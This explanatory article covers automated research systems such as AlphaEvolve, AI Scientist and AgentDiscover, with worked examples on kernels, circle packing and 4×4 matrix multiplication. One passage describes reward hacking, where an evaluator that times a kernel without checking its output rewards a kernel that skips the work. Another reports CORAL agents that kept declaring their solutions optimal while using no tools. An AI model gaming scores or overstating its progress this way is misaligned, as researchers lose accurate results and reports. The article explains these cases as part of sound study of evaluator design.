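# Evolutionary program search and AI scientist agents as ways to automate research

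## Who chooses the next step and who judges the result

Researchers have begun to hand parts of their work to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer written prompts with text or computer code. The systems built on these models fall into two broad families. In evolutionary program search, a model writes many variants of a program, a computer scores each one, and the model uses the better ones to write the next round. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Research agents cover more of a study. Their language models propose hypotheses, plan or run experiments, and rank the results or write them up. Examples include Sakana AI's The AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist.

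Making a training kernel faster shows most of the differences. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large matrices, on a specialised chip. Training a large language model involves running the same kernels many times, so a small saving in each run adds up. To speed up the multiplication, engineers cut the matrices into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the quirks of the compiler, the software that turns code into chip instructions. Engineers usually write a rule of thumb for choosing the size, and writing a good one is slow.

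Suppose an engineer pastes the current rule into a chatbot and asks for a better one. The reply is a rollout, one sampled output of the model. Asking again produces another rollout, usually a different one, and researchers measure search budgets in rollouts. To learn which reply is best, the engineer needs an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns a score. Here the evaluator would check that the rule gives the correct product and time the run. The engineer can store the candidates and their scores in an archive and start later attempts from it. Some archives hold ideas instead of programs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a version of the AI Scientist that begins by growing an archive of research directions and hypotheses.

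An agent is a language model that chooses its own sequence of actions. On the kernel job, it might open the source code, time the old rule on several matrix shapes and write a test before editing anything. Whether it is used as a chatbot or an agent, the model runs inside a harness, which is the code that controls what the model sees, what it may do and which results are kept.

The horizon is the length of the chain of actions before a person or program judges the outcome. A single reply has a short horizon, and an agent that works on the kernel all day has a long one. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures the horizon of a whole research run in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, because running time also depends on how many agents work in parallel. Its longest runs reach a billion tokens. A long search can also consist of steps with short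 horizons. An AlphaEvolve run may last for days, but each candidate comes from one or a few calls to a model.

### Choosing the next step

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) splits program search into three roles. A search algorithm selects which past candidates to show the proposer, the proposer writes a new candidate, and an evaluator scores it. The proposer is always a language model, but who fills the other two roles varies between systems. The same is true of research agents. Both kinds of system can therefore be classified by who chooses the next step and who judges the result. This gives four combinations, each with a real example, though some examples fit only loosely.

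| | A program judges | Models and people judge |
|---|---|---|
| **A set procedure chooses** | AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist |
| **A model chooses** | AgentDiscover | AI Scientist-v2 |

AlphaEvolve runs a fixed search loop that people wrote before the run. In each round, the code draws earlier programs from an archive, puts them in a prompt, uses a model to generate a change, and scores the changed program. The model does not choose which earlier programs go into the prompt.

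Google used this loop on a real version of the kernel job, for a kernel that helps to train its Gemini models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the engineers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and gave half of them to the search. They kept the other half as a held-out test, from which the search never received feedback. Each candidate rule ran on real chips, and its runtime was its score. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of that time. Novikov and colleagues write that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering time at weeks.

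In AgentDiscover, the model runs the search. A coding agent looks up past attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and decides which directions to drop, while a separate server keeps the evaluator out of the agent's reach. Such an agent working on the Gemini kernel might time the old rule on every shape, find that a few awkward shapes cause most of the delay, and write a special case for them. A model inside AlphaEvolve could write the same special case, but it could not collect the timings itself, so the evaluator or the prompt would have to supply them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested their agent on a related task, a take-home exercise from Anthropic scored by the number of cycles a simulated processor needs. The agent reached 960 cycles, about 154 times faster than the naive version.

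They argue for letting agents direct the search because a stronger model then improves the search as well as the candidates, whereas under a fixed loop it can improve only the candidates. The risk is that agents left in charge may stop working. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of CORAL, another system in which agents direct the search, on a kernel for graphics chips. The last improvement came at 231 million tokens, but the run went on to a billion. After that improvement, the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools.

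In Zhang and colleagues' own system, the harness keeps all the records and builds a fresh context for every call. One model, the Advisor, reads a summary and assigns experiments, which other models carry out. The Advisor chooses the next step, but it does so based on evidence that fixed code has selected for it.

AI Scientist-v2 also divides the choice between fixed rules and a model. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of experimentation: a working prototype, tuning, the main research agenda, and ablations, which test how much each component of a method matters. People wrote the stages and their stopping rules. The prototype stage ends when a basic version runs, and the last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. Within a stage, a model plans each experiment, writes the code and picks which working experiment to develop further, but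 a preset probability determines whether the system goes back to repair a failed experiment instead. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* calls this kind of arrangement a workflow, which follows a defined path but can leave room for an agent's own decisions at each step. AI Scientist-v2 belongs in the model's row because the model decides what to test and how within each stage, and those decisions are most of what a researcher would mean by choosing the next step.

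Co-Scientist's designers, by contrast, largely set its steps in advance by dividing the work among specialised agents. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* lists separate agents that generate, review, rank and refine hypotheses. But a supervisor agent still allocates resources and manages the queue of work, and a scientist can step in with ideas and feedback.

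### Judging the result

In the kernel example, a program can judge the results, and it gives a bad score to a tiling rule that slows the kernel down, however persuasive the model's explanation. This matters because language models make confident mistakes, and in a loop that builds each candidate on earlier ones, a mistake that got through would become the starting point for others. Novikov and colleagues credit programmatic scoring with letting AlphaEvolve largely avoid this problem and so keep evolving code over many steps.

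An evaluator program protects against bad results only if it checks for them. If it timed a multiplication kernel without checking the product, a kernel that skipped the multiplication would get the best score. This is reward hacking, getting a high score without accomplishing the task, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work allowed it. Google ruled out the crudest form for its Gemini kernel by letting the search change only the tiling rule, not the arithmetic.

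Given the same job, Co-Scientist would instead search the literature and return a ranked list of proposals, perhaps a new tile layout with an argument for why it should reduce data movement. A model judge, which is a language model that grades or compares outputs, would rank the proposals based only on their text. Engineers would still have to build the top few and time them. This would be a poor use of the system, and Google Cloud directs readers who want algorithmic discovery to AlphaEvolve.

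AI Scientist-v2 would run code and record timings, but it would produce a short paper about a tiling idea. A model chooses which experiment to continue based on measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots, so it may not choose the fastest kernel. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a machine learning workshop, where human reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. People had also judged the system's work earlier, when they picked which of its ideas to pursue and which finished manuscripts to submit.

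Several systems use more than one judge. AlphaEvolve can call a separate model to grade qualities that are hard to write into a scoring function, such as a program's simplicity, then add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fail. People sometimes make the final check too. When Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up compiler-generated code for another kernel, the search tested each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

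*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) goes further in mixing judges. It describes a successor to AI Scientist-v2 in which an evaluator scores each candidate program, a rubric (a list of requirements) checks whether the candidate implements the planned idea, and a model reviewer grades the finished paper. The score and the rubric have separate effects. A kernel that ran faster without using the planned idea could become the new best program while the idea stayed marked as unfinished, whereas a slow kernel that used the idea would complete it without becoming the new best program. An agent can also draft the evaluator from a researcher's brief, with other agents checking the draft, so even a score computed by a program may depend on a model's judgment of what to measure.

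The word "agentic" does little to distinguish these systems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve "an agentic framework" and then describes a fixed loop. Novikov and colleagues call it a coding agent, Google Cloud presents Co-Scientist as an agent, and Yamada and colleagues call AI Scientist-v2 an agentic system. Together with AgentDiscover, these systems occupy all four corners of the table. A stricter usage would reserve the word for systems in which a model picks its own actions, but readers still couldn't tell from it who judges the result. AgentDiscover and AI Scientist-v2 both let a model make much of the choice about what to do next, but AgentDiscover ends with a cycle count that anyone with the evaluator can reproduce, while AI Scientist-v2 ends with a paper that somebody has to read and assess.

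### Questions that no program can score

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) call problems like the kernel "scorable scientific tasks" in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Their system searches for scientific software that maximises a quality metric, and its tasks include predicting neural activity in zebrafish. Scorable work therefore extends well beyond mathematics and chip engineering to include any question where a program can compare an answer with existing data.

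No program can calculate from a protein's name how much patients would benefit from a drug that blocks it. That evidence has to come from cells, animals and eventually people. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues state the same limit for AgentDiscover. Although the two systems differ completely in who runs the search, neither has a score to improve on this problem. Who chooses the next step affects how well a system searches, but the system can only take on problems whose results a program can judge.

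AI Scientist-v2 would not get much further. It runs machine learning experiments, so it might train a model on public data about known drug targets and write a paper on how well the model predicts them, but it would not test the protein itself.

Google Cloud lists finding drug targets as one use of Co-Scientist. The system would propose candidate proteins, give a mechanism for each, rank them and suggest experiments. Scientists would then choose a few to test in the laboratory. AlphaEvolve can use thousands of model samples, and up to about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, because its evaluations need no laboratory work. Laboratory tests of proteins are slow and far fewer can be run, so a model first ranks the proteins to help scientists decide which to test. Its ranking is a forecast of what the experiments will show.

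A question can move from one kind to the other if someone builds a score for it. Google built one for assigning work to machines in its data centres. Trying thousands of untested rules on the live fleet would have been reckless, so engineers scored them in a simulator built from past workloads, tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then deployed it. Measurements across the fleet agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. A similar stand-in for the protein question might be a simulation of how tightly a drug molecule binds to each protein, and AlphaEvolve could already work with such a score. But tight binding doesn't guarantee that a drug helps patients, and checking that would take a clinical trial, whereas Google only needed measurements after deployment.

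Even where a score is possible, defining it can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Often they could work out what to ask for only after seeing the system's results from an earlier version of the request.

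## How AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop works

The researcher writes AlphaEvolve's evaluator, a Python function called `evaluate`. It can return several scores, which AlphaEvolve tries to maximize. For mathematical problems, the function is usually very simple. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a search for the largest graph (a network of points and lines) with some property. The function runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks that it has the property and returns its size.

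The researcher also supplies a starting program and marks each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change with a comment line before and after it. The code outside these blocks stays fixed and connects the evolving parts to `evaluate`. The starting program must run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The researcher also describes the problem in ordinary language, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* explains that this description goes into the model's prompt.

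For example, one problem Google tried was to fit 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635. An `evaluate` function for this problem would run the candidate program to get 26 centres and 26 radii, check that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and return the sum of the radii.

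### One round on a toy archive

Suppose the archive holds four packing programs, split between two separate populations called islands. On each island, it keeps the best short program and the best long one. The programs and scores below are invented, and a real archive would be much larger.

| Program | Island | Length | How it places the circles | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Short | Five-by-five grid, with the last circle in a gap | 2.54 |
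| B | 1 | Long | Starts from the grid, then shifts the centres with a numerical optimiser | 2.60 |
| C | 2 | Short | Rings around the centre, with equal radii in each ring | 2.10 |
| D | 2 | Long | Tries many random layouts and keeps the best | 2.27 |

**Sampling.** At the start of each round, the archive's code draws a parent, which is the program the model will modify, and some "inspirations", which the model sees as further examples. Suppose the code picks island 2, with C as the parent and D as the inspiration. If it always picked the top scorer as the parent, every round would start from B. The sampling rule has to balance improving the best programs against exploring others.

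**The prompt.** Code then fills in a template. In the sample prompt that Novikov and colleagues print, the template opens by telling the model to act as an expert software developer. Earlier programs follow with their scores, then the current program with its scores, the rules for writing an edit, and a request for a new idea. In the toy round, the model would therefore see:

- the description of the packing problem
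- D's code and its score of 2.27
- C's code and its score of 2.10, with a note that C is the program to improve
- the format for its answer

The prompt would include nothing from A or B, and nothing to show that another program had already reached 2.60. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also give alternative wordings for parts of the template, and the code picks among these at random to make the replies more varied.

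**The edit.** The model replies with a short explanation and one or more search-and-replace blocks. Each block quotes a piece of the current program exactly and gives the text that should replace it. For program C, one block might contain this:

```python
# Text to find
radii = equal_radii(centres)

# Replacement
radii = largest_radii(centres)
```

A second block would add the new function `largest_radii`. Once the centres are fixed, the limits on the radii are simple, because two circles overlap only if their radii sum to more than the distance between their centres. So a standard solver can find the best radii almost instantly. The format lets a model change a few lines in a file of several hundred without copying the rest. If the program is very short, users can have the model rewrite all of it.

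For the 2025 results, Google used two models for this step. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was faster, supplied most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

**Execution and scoring.** Code applies the edit to C to produce a new program, E, and then runs E. Users can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, so that a candidate advances only if it has done well enough in every earlier stage. E might first have to pack five circles, a quick test that catches programs that crash, and then all 26. Suppose E scores 2.31. An edit that just made every circle bigger would fail the overlap check.

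**Storage.** E is a short program on island 2, so it is compared only with C. E scores 2.31 to C's 2.10 and replaces it. D stays in the archive even though E scores higher, because D is still the best long program on its island. In a later round, the code might draw E as the parent and D as the inspiration, and the model might then combine the rings with random restarts.

In this round, the model chose only how to change C. Code selected C and D, assembled the prompt, ran the tests and kept E. People had already decided what counted as a good packing, which lines the model could edit and how much computing the run could use. The model could not run E before submitting it, and it would receive E's score only if a later prompt included E.

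There are two partial exceptions. In a separate step, a model can suggest instructions and context for future prompts. AlphaEvolve stores these suggestions in their own database and evolves them alongside the programs, so models influence the wording of later prompts. Users can also have a model grade some qualities of a program, as the previous section described. In both cases, the fixed code still determines when the model runs and what happens to its output.

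In practice, AlphaEvolve runs many model calls and evaluations at the same time, without waiting for one round to finish before starting the next. This matters most when a single evaluation takes hours. A mutation can build on an earlier one only after the earlier program has a score, so slow evaluations limit how many successive improvements a run can make. Splitting each evaluation across many machines shortens the wait for a score.

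### Why the archive keeps weaker programs

The rule of one winner per length comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The algorithm sorts candidates into niches by features other than their score and keeps the best candidate in each niche. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features.

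An archive that kept only the top four scorers would soon hold B and three near-copies of B. Every prompt would then show the model much the same program, so its suggestions would probably become similar too, and the search could get stuck on a program that no small edit improves. This is a real danger in the packing problem because a five-by-five grid is an obvious layout for 25 circles but an awkward one for 26, so B may be close to the best that any grid can do.

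Niches alone wouldn't have been enough in the toy archive. In a single population with one short and one long niche, A would have eliminated C, and B would have eliminated D, leaving only grids. Islands are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good programs. This separation keeps an early success on one island from taking over the others before they develop their own approaches. However, the run spends part of its budget improving programs that are well behind the leader, some of which will never catch up.

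AlphaEvolve's real rules are more complicated than this. Novikov and colleagues write only that the database's algorithm was "inspired by a combination of" MAP-Elites and island models. They don't say how many niches and islands there are or how often programs move between islands.

Scoring programs on several metrics also seems to increase variety. Novikov and colleagues found that adding metrics often improved the result on the one metric they cared about. They guess that programs that excel on different metrics tend to work in different ways, so including several of them in a prompt leads the model to try more varied ideas.

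### FunSearch, the ancestor

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch used the same basic loop but evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language.

FunSearch also needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands, so AlphaEvolve can work on problems whose candidates take longer to evaluate. FunSearch required evaluations that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can use 100 hours of computing per candidate, which for a million candidates would add up to more than 11,000 years of computing time.

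Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, list several other differences. FunSearch used small models trained only on code and gained nothing from larger ones. Its prompts contained little besides earlier solutions, and it optimised one metric at a time. The comparison describes typical behaviour, so it doesn't show which change let AlphaEvolve use so many fewer samples. Better models and fuller prompts are both plausible reasons.

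### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49.

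Mathematicians already had methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind found a recursive method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, Novikov and colleagues describe 48 as the first improvement in 56 years. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first.

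All these recursive methods have the same form. Each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the resulting products. Two of Strassen's seven products are

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Adding them gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms have opposite signs, so they cancel.

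A 4×4 method with 48 products has 2,304 weights, 48 for each product. To be correct, it must pass 4,096 checks like this cancellation, one for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer. In each check, the weights must combine to exactly 1 if that pair of entries belongs in that entry of the answer, and to exactly 0 otherwise.

### Evolving a search instead of an answer

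The language models edited a program that searches for these 2,304 weights, rather than writing the weights themselves. Novikov and colleagues describe several ways to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve, including evolving the solution itself as text, evolving a function that builds the solution from scratch, and evolving an algorithm that searches for the solution within a fixed amount of computing. They suspect that functions suit highly symmetric solutions, because a short program can describe those, and that search algorithms suit irregular ones.

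For many of the other mathematical problems, each new search program started from the best construction found by the previous best program and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones were good at fine-tuning. The final construction could therefore come from a series of programs, and the last program might do badly if it had to start from nothing.

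For matrix multiplication, the starting program was a standard numerical search. It began with random weights, measured how far the resulting method was from true matrix multiplication, and repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the error. `evaluate` ran each evolved version from many random starting points and scored it higher for finding methods with fewer multiplications and for finding them from a larger share of the starting points. The second criterion is useful because the number of multiplications rarely changes. A program that reaches 49 multiplications from more starting points than its parent did is an improvement, even though it hasn't reached 48.

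AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to produce the program that found the 48-multiplication method. These mutations changed the optimiser, started the weights at smaller values and added random noise to several parts of the calculation so that the search would explore more. They penalised very large weights and occasionally replaced some weights with random values. They also penalised weights that were far from a whole number or a half, and made this penalty stronger as the search went on. Some of these are familiar machine-learning tricks, but getting so many of them to work together by hand would have taken a lot of trial and error.

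The last penalty reflects the researchers' request in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers. A numerical search ends with weights like 0.999, and in Strassen's method a weight of 0.999 on a₁₁ in p₂ would leave an error of −0.001 × a₁₁b₂₂ in the answer. This small error compounds when the method is used recursively. It might also be impossible to remove, because some matrix products can be approximated to any accuracy with fewer multiplications than any exact method needs.

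`evaluate` therefore rounded every weight to the nearest whole number or half before checking the method. For complex weights, it rounded the real and imaginary parts separately. Computers can add and multiply such numbers without rounding error, so each of the 4,096 checks either holds exactly or fails. If all of them hold, the method is proved correct for every pair of matrices, without anyone having to trust the search or the models that wrote it.

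### What one multiplication saves

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method is recursive. To multiply two large matrices, split each into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, multiply the blocks with 48 smaller matrix multiplications, and do the same inside each of those. If M(n) is the number of multiplications for matrices with n rows and columns, then

M(n) = 48 × M(n/4), which gives M(n) = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.793.

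Strassen's method needs n^(log₄ 49) multiplications, or about n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, which take five levels of splitting, the new method needs about 10% fewer.

Additions don't change the exponent. "Multiplications are everything," the computer scientist Chris Umans said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). But additions do affect the constant in front, and so how large the matrices must be before a method is faster. Complex weights also add work, because multiplying two complex numbers normally takes three or four multiplications of real numbers. For matrices that contain only real numbers, this easily outweighs saving one multiplication in 49.

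Dumas and colleagues soon removed that second obstacle by finding a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one with only rational weights, still using 48 multiplications. The converted method works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, then gave a systematic way to search for such conversions, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version that loses less precision to rounding.

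Reducing the number of additions took longer. The first rational version of the 48-multiplication method needed 315 other operations, for a total of about 10.84 × n^2.793 operations on large matrices. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut the 315 to 204 and the constant to about 7.38. By first converting the matrices to a more convenient form, they reduced the constant to 5.67, compared with 5 for the similar version of Strassen's method. Going by these leading terms alone, the 48-multiplication method would need fewer operations than Strassen's for matrices with more than about 4,500 rows, which is large but not unreasonably so. However, a lower operation count doesn't guarantee a faster program on a real chip.

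Nobody has yet reported a recursive method with 47 multiplications for ordinary numbers. Theorists using a different approach have made much more progress on the exponent, which describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. By 2024 they had lowered it to about 2.371, far below what AlphaEvolve's advance for 4×4 blocks gives. In November 2026 OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Human researchers had by then reproduced the half of the proof showing that 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

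### Removing parts of the loop

Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaEvolve contributes by removing parts one at a time. They ran these tests on the search for matrix multiplication methods and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

| What they removed | What the system did instead | Tested on |
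|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both problems |
| Context | Left the problem-specific background out of the prompt | Both problems |
| The stronger model | Used a single small model | Matrices |
| Evolving prompts | Kept the model from suggesting its own instructions | Matrices |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the function that measures the error | Matrices |

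Every removal made the results significantly worse. The test without evolution is the most informative because it amounts to asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly and keeping the best answer. With the same amount of compute, this did worse than building on earlier programs, so for these two problems, more samples could not replace the archive.

The evidence is thinner on the other parts. The researchers ran each setting three times and published the results as curves, without a table of figures. The full system mixes a small model with a large one partly to get more varied suggestions, so the worse results with only a small model could come from weaker suggestions or from less variety. No test replaced MAP-Elites or the islands with something simpler, such as always building on the best program so far. The tests support keeping an archive, but they don't show that it has to be this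 elaborate.

### Open versions

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but other groups have built similar open-source systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use on a large set of mathematical problems, names OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among them. OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's design closely, but it lets users use almost any language model, including one that runs on their own computer. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, adds a filter that compares each new program with those already in the archive and rejects near-duplicates before they reach the evaluator. This helps most when evaluations take a lot of computing.

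The details of the loop seem to matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a third open system that also uses islands, did better than both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems when its developers compared them with matched settings and budgets.

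## What evolutionary search has found and how much the loop adds

Besides the 4×4 case, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix with 90 multiplications, where the previous record was 93. For 3×3 matrices it only matched the existing record of 23. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the records it matched are probably already optimal.

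Most of the improvements were small. In the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around the central one, up from the previous record of 592. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered the best bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. One of the larger gains was in packing small hexagons into a big one, where it cut the side length of the big hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942.

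### The 67-problem study

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, covers a longer list of 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The four mathematicians set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures, so the counts are more informative than a list of successes would be. But they mostly chose problems that suit AlphaEvolve, where the aim is to build an object that scores well on a numerical measure, so the counts don't show how it would do on mathematics in general.

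Finding a better object also improves only one of the two bounds on a quantity such as the kissing number. A configuration of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. Proving that 594 is impossible would take an argument about every possible configuration, and the best such argument so far rules out only numbers above 868. AlphaEvolve can raise the lower bound, but Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use it to reduce the upper bound.

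Evolutionary search did best when the score changed smoothly, so that a slightly better program got a slightly better score. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the obvious one, the number of touching pairs, because it improved with each small step toward contact. The number of touching pairs doesn't change until two cylinders meet.

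A problem about curves shows what a long search can add. It starts with a curve that never goes below zero. The curve's mirror image slides across it, and a second curve plots how much the two overlap at each position. The goal is to make this second curve as close as possible to a flat-topped box, which would score 1. The record was 0.8892, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust the curve in the direction that improves the score fastest. Georgiev and colleagues later ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It found gradient-based methods after a few hours, and several hours later it reached 0.961 with a curve made of 50,000 steps.

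Many of the other results depended on expert hints. One problem resembles designing a ruler with as few marks as possible that can still measure every whole-number length up to some limit. AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the mathematicians gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical family of number sets. In another problem, about sets of points in a finite version of the plane, they told it only how small a set was possible. It had been finding much larger sets, but with this hint it soon started to improve and eventually reached that size. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem.

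Finding a general rule was harder than solving single cases. The Kakeya needle problem is to overlap thin triangles that point in different directions so that they cover as little area as possible. For a fixed number of triangles, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within ten steps. But when the team asked for a readable program that works for any number of triangles, AlphaEvolve's first programs did worse than Keich's construction on large numbers. Its programs caught up only after the team suggested that construction in the prompt as a starting point.

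It had more success with a related problem in finite spaces, where it found a general construction in three dimensions. Google's Deep Think, a reasoning model, proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof turned that proof into code that a computer could check. The proof for a four-dimensional construction was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Both constructions improve only the smaller terms in the formula for the size.

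Mathematicians have sometimes learned something from the program itself. In October 2025, a group studying shuffles of a deck of cards used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of shuffles with a complicated structure between them, and it produced about 50 lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that Jordan Ellenberg noticed the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group studied the shorter version and found large higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for, inside a structure that mathematicians had studied for decades.

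Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where the main obstacle is the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert might have matched any one of the results in a few months, but the team, working outside their own fields, got comparable results in a day or two. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. On one easy problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in model calls.

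### Gains in Google's systems and elsewhere

The engineering gains, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, are also small percentages, but they apply to very large systems. The scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources is a formula of a few lines that compares the shares of a machine's free processor time and memory that a job would use. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it. Language models use an operation called attention to relate the words in a text to each other. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for this operation by 32% and the code around that kernel by 15%.

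AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was to remove some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the main benefit was finding it earlier. Novikov and colleagues write in an update that by May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design and had built another AlphaEvolve circuit into the next generation of chips. They also credit it with a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each storage request, and with ideas that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

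Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that Google's service writes the modified programs and customers score them on their own machines. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error in its demand forecasts by more than 5% in about 200 iterations. The warehousing company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over a system it had already heavily optimised.

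These results are useful, but they don't show how much the evolutionary loop contributed, because each one also depended on a capable model, a good evaluator and people who knew the problem. Separating these contributions requires running simpler methods with the same model and budget.

### Comparing the loop with simpler sampling

Novikov and colleagues' own tests found that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, but they covered only two problems. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and compared three methods on them:

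- **Independent sampling** asks the model for a program many times and keeps the best one. The model never sees an earlier attempt.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for a batch of programs, runs them, and shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors before asking for the next batch. It doesn't favour the programs that scored well.
- **ShinkaEvolve** runs a full evolutionary search with an archive.

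Each method had a budget of $20 for model calls per problem. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. Careless setup probably wasn't the reason ShinkaEvolve did badly, since its lead developer helped with its runs and two of the paper's authors were at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve, one as an employee and the other as an intern.

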